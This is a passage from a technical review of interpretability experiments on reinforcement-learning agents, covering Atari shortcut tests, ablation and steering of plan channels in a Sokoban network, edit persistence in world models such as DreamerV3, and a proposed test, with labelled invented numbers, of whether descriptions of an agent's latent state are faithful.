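| Training algorithm | Ordinary Pong | Frozen opponent |
|---|---|---|
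| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

The earlier result therefore holds for five of the six algorithms, and longer training didn't prevent it. IMPALA is the exception, since its small drop is within the margin of error. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the way IMPALA collects data and updates its network may help, but they did not test this. They also mention its different image-processing network as a possible reason. That explanation is unlikely if, as the paper's appendix says, their PPO agents used a similar network, but the main text describes the PPO network differently.

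The study covered 17 games, most of them changed in ways that should make them easier or about as hard as before. In a comparison on 15 games, human players improved on 13 after the change, while most agents got much worse.

Some results provide the behavioural evidence that the Breakout tunnel experiment lacked. In Space Invaders, moving the player's protective shields three pixels to the right cut DQN's score from 4,173 to 475, so its play depended heavily on the shields' exact position. PPO's score fell only from 1,406 to 1,158.

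The importance of a detail can also differ between agents playing the same game. Making all the bricks in Breakout red had little effect on PPO, which scored 413 instead of 391, but reduced i-DQN's score from 259 to 103. A claim about the bricks' original colours might therefore be idle in a description of PPO but relevant in a description of i-DQN. Making the paddle and ball red, however, reduced PPO's score to 4.

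Blüml and colleagues take these failures as evidence that agents rely on shortcuts, such as watching the opponent in Pong. This conclusion is too strong for some games. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to rescue a young kangaroo but can earn more points by punching monkeys. When the researchers removed the monkeys and other dangers, PPO's score fell from 13,525 to 0. But in the *HackAtari* experiments, PPO agents trained on this safer version also scored 0.

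The change removed the agents' main source of points, and PPO did not learn another way to score even after training on the changed game. A score of 0 therefore doesn't show that the original agent was using the wrong information to choose its actions. The Pong result is more convincing because retrained agents could play the altered game well.

### What changes inside the agent

Changing the game avoids some of the problems of editing a latent state directly. The experimenter doesn't have to find the directions that represent a paddle or remove them without damaging something else. The agent processes a complete screen in the usual way, so its latent state is less likely to contain contradictory information. But the changed game can still be unfamiliar to the agent, as when the score in Amidar counted down from 3,000.

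The main disadvantage is that one change to the game can affect many variables in the agent's latent state. Atrey and colleagues call an intervention "fat-hand" if it unintentionally changes other relevant things, such as when the player is moved to a new position. Freezing the opponent in Pong also affects which balls it returns and how long the rallies last. Every later screen may differ from what the agent would otherwise have seen, and the final score combines all these effects.

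A narrower test would measure the action probabilities π(s) at a single moment. An experimenter could move only the opponent's paddle in a recorded screen and measure how far the probabilities shift, then restore the paddle and do the same with the ball. Many Atari agents receive the last four frames together, so the experimenter would have to edit all four consistently. Repeating the test over many screens would show how much the agent depends on each object, without the effects that build up during a game.

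Agents with memory are harder to test in this way. Atrey and colleagues warn that their method would not work well for repeated changes when an agent has memory. If an experimenter moved the opponent's paddle halfway through a DreamerV3 agent's game, the agent's recurrent memory h would still reflect the paddle's earlier positions and conflict with the new screen. Making the change from the start of the game would reduce this problem. None of the six algorithms in the Pong comparison trains a world model, so we don't know whether DreamerV3 would depend on the opponent as much.

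Even a perfectly controlled change to the screen can't show whether an agent responds to the opponent's paddle itself or uses the paddle to estimate the ball's position. Both would produce the same change in behaviour, but they call for different descriptions of the latent state. To distinguish them, an experimenter has to edit the latent state directly, as researchers have done with a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

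## Ablating labelled plan channels in a Sokoban-playing network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one stands on a target square. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible to solve. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) labelled most of the hidden state of a network that plays this game. They then ablated the parts labelled as holding its plan and, separately, everything else. No other published experiment appears to come closer to running both tests on the latent state of an agent that uses no words.

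### What the 96 channels represent

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, had trained the network by trial and error, with rewards for placing boxes on targets and a small penalty for each move. The network has only 1.29 million parameters. It isn't a world-model agent like DreamerV3, because it wasn't trained to predict future screens, but it does have a memory. Its three layers each run three times per move, and their hidden state carries over from one move to the next.

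Each layer has 32 channels, for a total of 96. A channel is a 10-by-10 grid of numbers, one for each square of the level. After the researchers corrected for a shift of a square or two, a number's position in the grid showed which square it was about. They inspected all the channels by hand and sorted them into groups.

| Label | Channels | What the channel represents |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | squares from which a box will move in one particular direction |
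| Agent movement | 10 | squares from which the agent will move in one particular direction |
| Combined path | 29 | a mixture of planned moves in several directions |
| Next action | 8 | the agent's next move |
| Entity | 8 | targets and, in some channels, boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | unknown |

The first three groups, 59 channels in all, hold the plan. If we take "the plan is in these 59 channels" as the description, it mentions those 59 and omits the other 37.

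The network has several channels for each direction, partly because two boxes may have to cross the same square at different times. If one box will cross the square going right and another will later cross it going down, the network keeps the later push in a long-term channel, which represents moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. After the first box has passed, the network transfers the later push to a short-term channel.

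To check the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's values from what was on the screen and the agent's later moves. The correlation between predicted and actual values averaged 0.66 for box channels, 0.48 for combined channels and 0.40 for unlabelled ones. When they used only what was on the screen, the correlations were 0.21, 0.23 and 0.16. So the unlabelled channels also carry information about future moves, nearly as much as the combined channels do.

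Some of the labels are also vague. The paper's channel-by-channel list describes one of the 29 combined channels as "unclear" and omits four others, so the division between the 59 and the 37 is less clear than the exact counts make it seem.

### Erasing what the channels remember

Suppose the agent has made ten moves and is about to receive the next screen. To ablate a group of channels, the experimenter first runs a copy of the network on only the previous screen, with its entire hidden state set to zero, as at the start of a level. The experimenter then overwrites only the chosen channels in the real network with the copy's values. The real network processes the new screen and makes its move. Presumably the experimenter repeats this before every move, since the outcome measured is whether the agent solves the level.

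Because Sokoban shows the whole level at all times, overwriting the channels removes only what the network had worked out over earlier moves, not facts about where things are. The replacement values resemble those the network produces at the start of every level, so they are less likely to be off-distribution than zeros or averages. A state that combines old and new channels may still be inconsistent, for example if they contain different routes for the same box.

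Taufeeque and colleagues also tried a cruder edit, replacing the whole hidden state with its average at the start of each move, and the network solved no levels. This shows that the network can't work with an average state, but it doesn't show which information was missing. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of wordless reasoning in a chess-playing model, applies six interventions of increasing severity because the choice of replacement can change the conclusion.

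With the gentler method, Taufeeque and colleagues obtained these results on levels of medium difficulty:

| Channels ablated | Number | Fall in solve rate (%) | Levels still solved (%, approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 77 |
| All except the plan channels | 37 | 10.5 ± 1.9 | 69 |
| Random plan channels | 37 | 41.3 ± 2.4 | 45 |
| All plan channels | 59 | 57.6 ± 2.8 | 32 |

The last column is based on the assumption that the falls are relative to the intact network's solve rate of 76.6%. This is probably what the paper means, since it describes solving no levels as a drop of 100%.

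The third row uses a random selection of 37 plan channels to control for the number of channels ablated. Overwriting 59 channels disturbs more of the network than overwriting 37, and might do more damage even if all the channels mattered equally. With 37 channels ablated in both cases, the fall is still about four times as large for plan channels as for the others.

The same row is some evidence against most plan channels being redundant. Ablating the random selection, which contained 63% of the plan channels, caused 72% of the full fall. If most channels were spare copies, the remaining 22 should have preserved more performance. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the duplicates also help the plan spread. Information moves only one square each time a layer runs, so channels in several layers let a route grow by several squares per move.

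With the plan channels ablated, the agent still solved about a third of the levels. It may have relied on memory in the other 37 channels, or it may have worked out its moves from the last two screens. The experiment lacks a comparison with all 96 channels ablated, which would show how much the agent depends on memory of any kind. Making the buzzsaws invisible similarly showed how much the CoinRun agent depended on seeing them.

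### Where the remaining 10.5% might come from

The 10.5% fall is too large to be noise, so the agent does use something it remembers outside the plan channels. The result is a reasonable test of the claim that the plan is all the network needs to remember. But it isn't a clean test of whether the whole table of labels is complete, because 16 of those 37 channels have labels. Ablating only the 21 unlabelled channels would test that, but Taufeeque and colleagues don't report doing so.

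A single labelled channel may account for part of the fall. It is one of the entity channels, and the paper lists it as "very important" because ablating it changed 18 of 20 levels. This channel responds to the agent's future positions as well as to boxes and targets, so "entity" doesn't fully describe it. The paper describes the unlabelled channels inconsistently, as "not very useful" in its table but as sometimes important, especially on harder levels, in the main text.

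The ablation also tests only memory. A channel can be essential to the agent's behaviour even if the network recalculates its contents on every move. The next-action channels seem to work this way. Editing four of them redirects the agent almost every time, but erasing their values from the previous move should do little harm, because the network can recalculate the next action. A small fall in performance therefore doesn't show that the agent could manage without these channels.

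The experiment also doesn't hold the plan channels fixed while it ablates the other channels. The plan channels still receive input from the ablated ones, so a disturbance there can alter the plan and then the agent's moves. Taufeeque and colleagues are confident that the unlabelled channels affect actions only through the short-term plan channels, because several of those predict the next action almost perfectly. But accurate prediction doesn't rule out other routes. A stricter sufficiency test would freeze the 59 plan channels for one move, perturb the unlabelled ones, let the network recalculate its next action and compare the action probabilities.

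Solve rates are also a coarse measure. An agent can change many of its moves and still finish the level, and newly solved levels offset newly failed ones. The 10.5% fall is a net loss of about 8 levels in 100, but many more moves could have changed.

### Redirecting the agent

Ablation shows that the plan channels matter, but not that their labels are correct. If a channel means "a box will move right from here", raising its value at a box's square should make the agent push the box right. Taufeeque and colleagues made such edits at 10,000 moves and counted how often the agent switched to the intended action. The table compares these edits with the 2024 study's edits, which used probes instead of labelled channels.

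| What the experimenter edited | Actions redirected (%) |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels that cover the whole grid | 99.7 ± 0.2 |
| Next-action channels at the agent's square | 98.9 ± 0.4 |
| Box and agent channels together | 88.1 ± 1.9 |
| Box channels | 86.3 ± 2.1 |
| Agent channels | 53.2 ± 2.1 |
| Probe for box movement (2024) | 82.5 ± 2.5 |
| Probe for agent movement (2024) | 20.7 ± 0.7 |

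According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the agent channels score low because they influence the action only when the agent isn't pushing a box. When it is, the box channels determine the move. The test included both kinds of move. Counting only the moves without a push would check this explanation. If it is right, the agent channels' score should rise to about the level of the box channels.

The probe scores are best-case figures because the experimenter tries all three alternative directions for each move and counts the edit as successful if any of them works. When Taufeeque and colleagues counted each direction separately in 2024, the scores were 49.3% for box movement and 7.1% for agent movement. The later study also used best-case scoring, so its 86.3% probably overstates how often a particular edit works.

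In the 2024 experiments, edits to a box's direction usually failed when the new direction would have trapped the box, for example against a wall that it later had to leave. The network may check a planned push against other information before making it, in which case the plan alone doesn't fully describe what determines the action. The researchers suggest another explanation, that the edit changed only one square and left contradictory information about the route in others. They also found that the agent usually returned to a better plan once the edits stopped.

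According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the probes did worse than the labelled channels because the probes also drew on channels that merely correlate with the plan. This explanation fits the large difference for agent movement. But the difference for box movement is less than 4 points, barely outside the margins of error, and the two studies seem to have used levels of different difficulty.

### Steering a similar network along the longer route

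*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used probes to describe a separately trained network of the same type. For each square, one probe predicts whether the agent will step onto it again and, if so, from which direction. A second predicts whether the agent will push a box off it and, if so, in which direction. A map of these predictions for the whole grid looks like a set of planned routes.

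A probe might compute the route from the layout of the level even if the network had not. Bush and colleagues therefore trained other probes on the screen alone, and these did much worse. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the routes decoded from its hidden state became more accurate, as we would expect if the network was still planning.

To test whether the agent uses these routes, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent always takes the short route. Each probe has a vector for every direction and one for "never". Before each move, the researchers added the "never" vector to the hidden state at squares along the short route. They also added the appropriate direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent began to follow it. An attempt succeeded if the agent solved the level by the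 long route.

The experiment used 200 levels in which the agent had two routes and 200 in which a box had two routes. The researchers repeated it with random vectors of similar size.

| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe vectors (%) | Agent's route: random vectors (%) | Box's route: probe vectors (%) | Box's route: random vectors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
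| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, and their success rates varied greatly. For the agent's route in layer 3, the five random probes had a mean success rate of 28% and a standard deviation of 38 points, so at least one must have succeeded on more than two thirds of the levels. This may be because the levels have only two routes, so anything that diverts the agent from the short one without disabling the agent can count as a success. When Bush and colleagues edited only the long route, success rates fell, and they fell much more for the agent's route than for the box's.

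Another of their experiments is harder to explain as a general disturbance. They built 200 levels that the agent always failed because it immediately pushed a box into the entrance of a corridor it needed to use. Adding the vectors for a better plan let the agent solve levels of this kind without the extra thinking time it would otherwise have needed. Some combinations of layer and edit did no better than random vectors, so the effect depends on where in the network the plan is added.

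These experiments support the claim that the routes influence behaviour, but Bush and colleagues didn't perturb the rest of the hidden state while holding the routes fixed. They therefore ran something like the necessity test on their description, but not the sufficiency test.

### Why the agent takes short routes

The agent in the labelled network usually pushes a box along the shortest route, but another experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues suggests that it doesn't do so because it prefers short routes.

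The network draws routes from both the boxes and the targets, extending them about one square at a time until they meet. If two routes compete for the same box, the one with the stronger values suppresses the other. The shorter route usually wins because it is complete sooner.

The researchers built a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7, and placed both routes in the network's starting hidden state with the last two squares of each missing. The network completed both and chose the longer one, which had reached the target with stronger values. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter. This is only one hand-built level, but "takes the route that connects first, or the stronger one if they tie" predicts both choices, while "prefers the shorter route" predicts the first incorrectly.

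They also tested how the network abandons a route that runs into a wall. In their account, the wall produces negative values, which spread back along the route and weaken it. They collected cases from 512 levels in which part of a route had faded next to a negative value, then made that value positive. This stopped the fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The short-term figure may be lower because negative values in those channels have other uses, such as suppressing a competing direction. They measured the state of the plan, not the agent's moves.

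### One small network and one game

Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more networks of the same design and used an automatic labelling method to look for the same structure. They found 28 to 36 movement channels in each network, including short-term and long-term ones. All four networks had the connections that extend routes, and most also had the pattern that makes competing directions suppress each other.

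This replication covers the labels and the connections but not the ablation, so the falls of 57.6% and 10.5% come from a single network. The automatic labels also don't fully match the manual ones in the original network, where the automatic method found 31 box channels and 7 agent channels and the manual count was 20 and 10.

Labelling 96 channels by hand is feasible, but labelling a large model this way would take far longer. The method also relies on people to recognise what each channel represents, and the labellers gave up on 21 of the 96. An alternative is to build the concepts into the agent. *Prism* (2026) does this with a Go-playing agent that assigns each position to a concept before choosing a move. Overriding the concept changed the move in 69.4% of trials.

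Some of the Sokoban agent's behaviour remains unexplained. It sometimes pushes one box a few times, switches to a second and then returns to the first, and the labels don't show what triggers the switch. Moving the agent by one square can also change which plan it chooses, for no apparent reason.

Sokoban also suits this method unusually well. The network processes the grid square by square, so each channel is a map that researchers can compare directly with the level. DreamerV3's memory h has no such layout, and the Sokoban experiments don't test descriptions of remembered facts that are no longer on the screen.

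## Following an edited state through a world model's imagined future

The Sokoban network sees the whole level before every move. A world model can also run without new input, using each prediction to make the next. An edit to its state may then fade, persist or grow, and the unedited parts of the state may undo it. A test that measures only the next action would miss these later effects.

For a small edit, let δₖ be the difference between the edited and unedited states after k steps. Then:

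δₖ₊₁ ≈ Jₖ δₖ

The matrix Jₖ describes how a small change in the state at one step alters the state at the next. After eight steps, a difference that shrinks to 0.8 of its size at each step is down to 17% of its original size, while one that grows by a factor of 1.1 at each step has more than doubled. The matrix can also change the difference's direction, so an edit that improves the first predicted frame may make later ones worse.

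### Repairing one imagined frame

*RolloutFaith* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of world model by making a single edit and following its consequences. DreamerV3 predicts from its memory h and its code z. STORM has a similar code but uses a transformer that looks back over a stored history. DIAMOND has no hidden memory and generates each frame from the previous four. The study used versions trained for three tasks: Crafter (a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft), Cartpole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and CoinRun.

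Each model received some real frames and then predicted four frames by itself. The researchers edited its internal values while it produced the next frame, stopped editing, and let it predict eight more. A parallel run used the same actions and random draws without the edit, so any difference between the two runs came from the edit.

The main edit, reference activation patching, replaces the values behind a predicted frame with values computed from real frames. In DreamerV3, the replaced values are the 512 numbers that set the probabilities for the code z, and the memory h stays as it was. For DreamerV3 and STORM, the reference includes the real frame that the model is predicting, while for DIAMOND it includes only earlier frames.

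Yao and colleagues scored each predicted frame from 0 to 100 against the real one. The score measures the overlap of the cart and pole in Cartpole, the correct tiles in Crafter and the correct terrain in CoinRun. They then calculated:

immediate gain = score of the edited frame − score of the same frame without the edit

sustained gain = average of the same difference over the next eight frames

In one STORM rollout of CoinRun, patching raised terrain accuracy from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70.0% with the edit and 61.3% without it, so the gain had fallen from 24 points to 9. The researchers picked this case because it shows a clear repair followed by a decline. On average, patching STORM on CoinRun produced an immediate gain of only 6.17 points and a sustained gain of 3.35 points.

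The table gives the average gain in points for each of the nine combinations. The last column gives the best sustained gain from ten "fitted editors", which estimate the correction without seeing the reference values.

| Model and task | Patching: immediate | Patching: sustained | Patching: eighth step | Best fitted editor: sustained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND, Crafter | 15.23 | 10.76 | 8.02 | 0.31 |
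| DIAMOND, Cartpole | 5.97 | 9.01 | 12.71 | 0.32 |
| DIAMOND, CoinRun | 7.62 | 4.14 | 1.47 | 2.25 |
| DreamerV3, Crafter | 2.71 | 1.24 | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| DreamerV3, Cartpole | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 3.22 |
| DreamerV3, CoinRun | 1.06 | 1.20 | 1.18 | 0.38 |
| STORM, Crafter | 8.32 | 3.62 | 1.97 | 2.06 |
| STORM, Cartpole | 12.05 | 8.90 | 8.09 | 0.66 |
| STORM, CoinRun | 6.17 | 3.35 | 2.65 | 0.44 |

Patching produced a positive sustained gain in every combination, and all nine 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. In five combinations, the average gain shrank as the researchers included more future frames. In DIAMOND's Cartpole predictions it grew, probably because the unedited run drifted further from reality with each frame. A lasting gain doesn't show that the corrected content survived intact, because the edited run may just have drifted less than the unedited one.

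Another control supports this caution by showing that later frames can improve even if the edit contains outdated information. When the researchers patched DreamerV3 on Crafter with reference values from eight steps earlier, the edited frame became slightly worse than the unedited one (−0.48 points), but the sustained gain was still 0.42 points, a third of the gain from up-to-date values.

### Why edits based on probes had little effect

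Two of the fitted editors train a probe to predict the scene's contents, then move the internal values in the direction that should produce the desired scene. This is an obvious way to turn a claim such as "there is a platform here" into an edit. Across the two editors and nine combinations, 14 of the 18 sustained gains were within 0.6 points of zero, and 12 of the confidence intervals included zero.

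Patching the same values had much larger effects in most combinations, so these small effects don't mean that the information was unused. To find out why the fitted editors fell short, Yao and colleagues scaled the reference patch to the size of an editor's edit. LoReFT, one of these editors, learns to adjust a few directions in the state so that the edited frame looks right.

For STORM on Crafter, LoReFT's sustained gain was −1.07 points, while a reference patch of the same size gained 3.43, so LoReFT's edit was in the wrong direction. For DIAMOND on Crafter, LoReFT gained 0.18 points and a reference patch of the same size gained only 0.48, compared with 10.76 for the full patch, so the edit was mainly too small.

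The editors had only 15 to 36 training examples per task. In 68 of 90 cases, their sustained gain was lower on the test data than on the validation data, and in 25 it went from positive to negative. If a necessity test edits the state with a probe and shows no effect, the reason may be a bad edit. Patching in values from a real state shows how much effect a better edit could have had.

LoReFT did better than reference patching only for DreamerV3 on Cartpole, where it gained 3.22 points and patching gained 0.92. However, it still gained 3.22 when the researchers requested no change to the predicted scene, so it must have learned a general correction that had little to do with the requested content. The probe edit that worked best for STORM on Crafter did much better on this control, where its gain fell from 2.06 points to 0.31.

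Yao and colleagues also trained a version of LoReFT to improve the four frames after the edited one. Its sustained gain was higher than the original's in five of the nine combinations, and for DIAMOND on Cartpole it rose from 0.32 to 3.24 points. But there, too, the gain was still 3.24 when the edit requested no change. Experimenters who test a description by inserting a false claim should therefore also insert the original claim, which ought to leave the rollout unchanged.

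### Which part of the state preserves an edit

To locate the part of the state that preserves an edit, Yao and colleagues used component restoration. One step after the edit, they returned one part of the state to its value in the unedited run and let the model continue. They then compared the average gain over steps 9 to 24 with the gain when they restored nothing. Restoring both parts reproduced the unedited future exactly. These are the results for reference patching on Cartpole:

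| Model | Nothing restored | Newest frame or code restored | Earlier frames, memory or history restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND | 12.88 | −1.20 | 11.97 |
| DreamerV3 | 1.22 | 1.09 | 0.12 |
| STORM | 5.54 | 2.44 | 2.74 |

In DIAMOND, the edit persisted through the newest frame, and the other two tasks gave the same result. The comparison is somewhat uneven because two of the three earlier frames seem to predate the edit. They would be identical in both runs, so restoring them would change nothing.

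In DreamerV3, the edit persisted through the memory h, again in all three tasks. The edit first changes only the code z, but the next memory update uses z, which carries the change into h. During imagined rollouts, the model draws each new z from probabilities computed from h. Restoring z alone removes little of the edit's effect because the next z again reflects the edited memory.

In STORM on Cartpole, restoring the code lowered the gain by 3.10 points, and restoring the history lowered it by 2.80. Together, these drops slightly exceed the whole gain of 5.54. If the code and history held duplicate copies, restoring either one would have lowered the gain by almost nothing, as with the toy agent's key and open door. They therefore seem to preserve largely different shares of the effect.

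Restoring one part also creates a mixed state that may disrupt the model. To estimate this disruption, the researchers repeated the procedure after random edits of the same size. For reference patching on Cartpole, restoring DreamerV3's memory or either part of STORM produced clearly larger losses than it did after random edits. For STORM on Crafter, the intervals included zero. The researchers did not run this control on DIAMOND or on CoinRun.

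These results affect how to test a description that covers only part of the state. Suppose the description is "a guard is nearby", and the experimenter removes the guard from DreamerV3's z but leaves it in h. The guard may disappear from one imagined frame and return in the next, so a necessity test on the later frames would show almost no effect even if the claim were true and important. To avoid this, the experimenter has to edit both parts or repeat the edit at every step.

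The sufficiency test has a related problem. If the experimenter holds h fixed and perturbs only z at each step, a description of h may look complete even though it omits something in h that affects the rollout.

*RolloutFaith* does not itself test descriptions. Its patching replaces a whole set of internal values instead of the content of one claim, and its scores measure the accuracy of predicted images, not the agent's actions.

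### Facts the state contains and consequences it gets wrong

Earlier work on world models mostly tested whether probes could read facts from the models' states. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) applied probes to DIAMOND and to IRIS, which predicts games as sequences of image tokens. In Breakout, a linear probe on IRIS explained 85% of the variance in the ball's horizontal position and more than 99% for the paddle. A probe on the raw pixels located the paddle almost as well but failed on the ball, so only the ball result shows that IRIS made a fact easier to read than it was in the pixels.

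Zhang then shifted IRIS's internal state along the probes' directions. Larger shifts changed the next prediction more, with correlations of at least 0.96. Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations, but the evidence is weak because larger shifts in almost any direction would probably change the prediction more, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. A better test would check whether the predicted ball moves in the direction of the shift and by the right amount.

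Even if a model's state contains a fact, the model may predict the wrong consequences from it. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested this with three trained copies of LeWorldModel, which learns to predict its own encoding of future video. The task was Cheetah, in which a simulated animal learns to run. Vakalis applied the same actions from the same starting point for five steps in the simulator and in the model, then compared the actions' effects on the animal's speed.

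Vakalis used a probe on the imagined states only after checking on real states that it could read the animal's current speed and detect how different actions had changed that speed five steps later. The measure was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions of the actions' effects and 0 for predictions no better than assuming no effect. The three models scored between −6.33 and −3.36, far worse than assuming no effect.

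The imagined state as a whole changed in roughly the right direction: the cosine similarity between its change and the real one was 0.85 to 0.89. But the part of the change that the probe reads as speed was almost unrelated to the real effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. Comparing whole states would have missed this error, just as a reconstruction of an activation can be good overall but miss a small, important fact.

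The probe may account for some of the poor result. Even on real states, it explained only 13% to 20% of the variance in the actions' effects, and because it was fitted to real states, it may be less accurate on imagined ones. The result also varied by model and task. Five models of another type, PreJEPA, scored close to 0 on Cheetah, and on a second task only one of three LeWorldModel copies scored below 0.

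Vakalis also looked for a task variable in several parts of DreamerV3's state. Only the probabilities from which the model draws z passed the readability check at every stage of training. The sampled z, the memory h, and the two together all failed. The actor receives only h and the sampled z, so a description of the agent based on those probabilities could be true of them but refer to information that never reaches the actor in usable form.

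The memory h may still contain the variable in a form that the probe couldn't read. Yao and colleagues' restoration experiment is a reason to take this possibility seriously, because h preserved the effects of their edits in DreamerV3. But the studies measured different things, and Vakalis did not test DreamerV3's imagined rollouts.

### Good play with unfaithful predictions

An agent can also play well even if its imagined future is inaccurate. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, call a world model faithful if it meets two conditions. One is that different situations in the environment must have different latent states. The other is:

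f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a))

Here s is the true situation, r converts it into a latent state, f is the environment's real response to action a, and f̂ is the model's prediction. Encoding the situation and then predicting the next latent state must give the same result as taking the action and then encoding what really happens. To measure this, the researchers had a model predict its latent state several steps ahead, then calculated how much of the variance its predictions explained in the states inferred from real observations. A faithful model would explain 100% of the variance, however many steps ahead it predicted.

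Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 (another agent that learns a world model from its task) and LeWM, the same kind of model that Vakalis used on Cheetah. The three environments were simple physical systems, including a version of Cartpole in which the agent has to swing the pole upright. They conclude that none of the models solved its task by faithfully modelling the environment.

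When the models received only images of Cartpole, the scores after ten steps were 63.8% for DreamerV3, 29.6% for TD-MPC2 and 96.7% for LeWM. Across the environments, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards even when their predictions were very inaccurate. LeWM's ten-step predictions were accurate, but it earned a reward of only 151 on Cartpole, below the paper's success threshold of 700.

The conclusion is too broad if it includes models that receive the true positions and velocities instead of images. With those inputs, LeWM scored 99.9% even after 30 steps and earned a reward of 757. The evidence is stronger for image-based models, but Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider show that noise in the encoder can ruin the score even when the predicted dynamics are exactly right. They also evaluated the models on random actions, which may lead to situations that an agent rarely meets in its own play.

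Velocities were harder to recover than positions. Nonlinear probes' errors were 3% to 22% of a shuffled baseline for velocities and mostly 0% to 7% for positions. When the researchers supplied the correct velocities at the start of a Cartpole rollout, TD-MPC2's score after ten steps rose from 29.6% to 80.8%, but DreamerV3's fell from 63.8% to 37.9%, which the researchers describe as no effect. In a description of an image-based agent, "the guard is moving left" may therefore deserve more doubt than "the guard is on the left".

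DreamerV3 can play well even when its rollouts are poor. Its actor learns from imagined futures but doesn't need to generate one before each move, and during play the encoder updates the state with every new image. Claims about what drives the next action and claims about what the model predicts therefore need separate measurements.

### A constructed test of one DreamerV3 description

No published study appears to have run either test on free-text descriptions of a world-model agent's latent state. Singh and colleagues tested image explanations of a DreamerV3 agent with 70 participants, and the 37 who saw the generated images were better than the others at identifying why the agent had failed. The study measured how useful the explanations are to people, not whether the agent depends on what the images show.

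In *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, Sobotka, Ijspeert and Bellegarda (2025) found that the agent stores memories sparsely and that small subnetworks are enough to control its goal-directed behaviour. This shows which parts of the network are sufficient to control behaviour, but not whether a sentence about the memory is complete.

The rest of this section is a proposal for running both tests. The agent, the description and all the numbers are invented.

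A DreamerV3 agent stands at a junction with a door on each side. Earlier, it picked up a key and saw a guard walk into the left-hand room. The guard is now out of sight, and the agent chooses the right-hand door with probability 0.90. The description of its state is "the agent has the key, the guard is in the left-hand room and the walls are blue".

The experimenter splits the description into its three claims and matches each to a variable in the simulator: whether the agent has the key, which room the guard is in, and the colour of the walls. All three claims are true. If a claim has no matching variable, as with "the agent is nervous", the experimenter records it as untestable.

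For the necessity test, the experimenter changes one variable and replays the episode with the same actions and random draws. Replaying from the beginning keeps the agent's memory consistent. In the guard example, the guard walks into the right-hand room instead. The simulator's records should show that nothing else differs by the time the agent reaches the junction.

The experimenter then gives the actor the complete state from the replay and compares its action probabilities with the original ones. With the guard on the right, the probability of choosing the right-hand door falls from 0.90 to 0.15, a distance of 0.75. The current image is the same in both cases, so this difference must come from the agent's memory.

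To test what the model expects, the experimenter starts an imagined rollout from each state. Both follow the same actions, going to the right-hand door and trying to open it, with the same random draws. After eight steps, the outcome is that the door has opened, that the guard has caught the agent, or neither. Over many repetitions, the probabilities of these outcomes are 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15 for the original state and 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10 with the guard on the right. The distance between the two sets is:

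(0.60 + 0.65 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.65

Comparing outcomes is better than comparing pixels, because changing the wall colour alters much of the image without affecting what happens. The outcomes must also be recognisable in the imagined frames. Yao and colleagues dropped Breakout from their study partly because their detector didn't find the ball in any of the 1,992 frames that DreamerV3 predicted.

The sufficiency test uses states from other episodes in which the agent reaches the same junction and all three claims are true, but other variables differ. One set comes from ordinary play. In another, the experimenter varies the facts that the description omits, including whether an alarm has rung. A third set serves as a control and fits a description of a different state: "no key, the guard is in the right-hand room, the walls are green".

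| Comparison with the original state (invented numbers) | Distance between actions | Distance between rollout outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Guard in the right-hand room | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| No key | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| Green walls | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| All three claims true, ordinary play | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| All three claims true, alarm rung in half the cases | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| All three claims true, no alarm | 0.02 | 0.03 |
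| Claims from another state's description | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Repeating the original episode with different random draws changes the actions by about 0.02 and the outcomes by about 0.03, so smaller distances can't be distinguished from random variation. The replays always change the fact being tested. Redrawing it with a fair coin, as in the earlier toy example, would change it only half the time and so give half the effect.

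The claim about the guard passes both versions of the necessity test. The claim about the key is idle for choosing a door, but it matters a great deal for the imagined future, because the door won't open without the key. The claim about the wall colour is idle for both. Testing only the next action would have made the key and the wall colour look equally irrelevant.

The description leaves out an important fact, whether an alarm has rung. A past alarm changes the action probabilities by 0.50 because it brings a second guard to the right-hand door. As with the toy agent's guard, the omission is hard to detect in ordinary play, because the alarm has rung in only 4% of the recorded cases. With alarms in half the cases, the distance between actions rises from 0.04 to 0.26, which is still lower than the 0.75 for the description from another state. Adding "no alarm has rung" reduces the distances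 to the level of random variation.

A single description from another state is a weak control, because it may happen to share the claim that matters. If it also placed the guard in the left-hand room, it would do as well as the original on actions. The experimenter should use descriptions from many states and report how often the original does better.

The experimenter can also test where the agent keeps the fact about the guard by combining the original memory h with the code z from the replay. If the agent still chooses the right-hand door, z alone is not responsible for the change. The experimenter can then put the replay's h into the original run and recompute z from it and the current image. Because the images and random draws are the same, this reproduces the replay's state exactly, so the actor doesn't receive a mismatched h and z.

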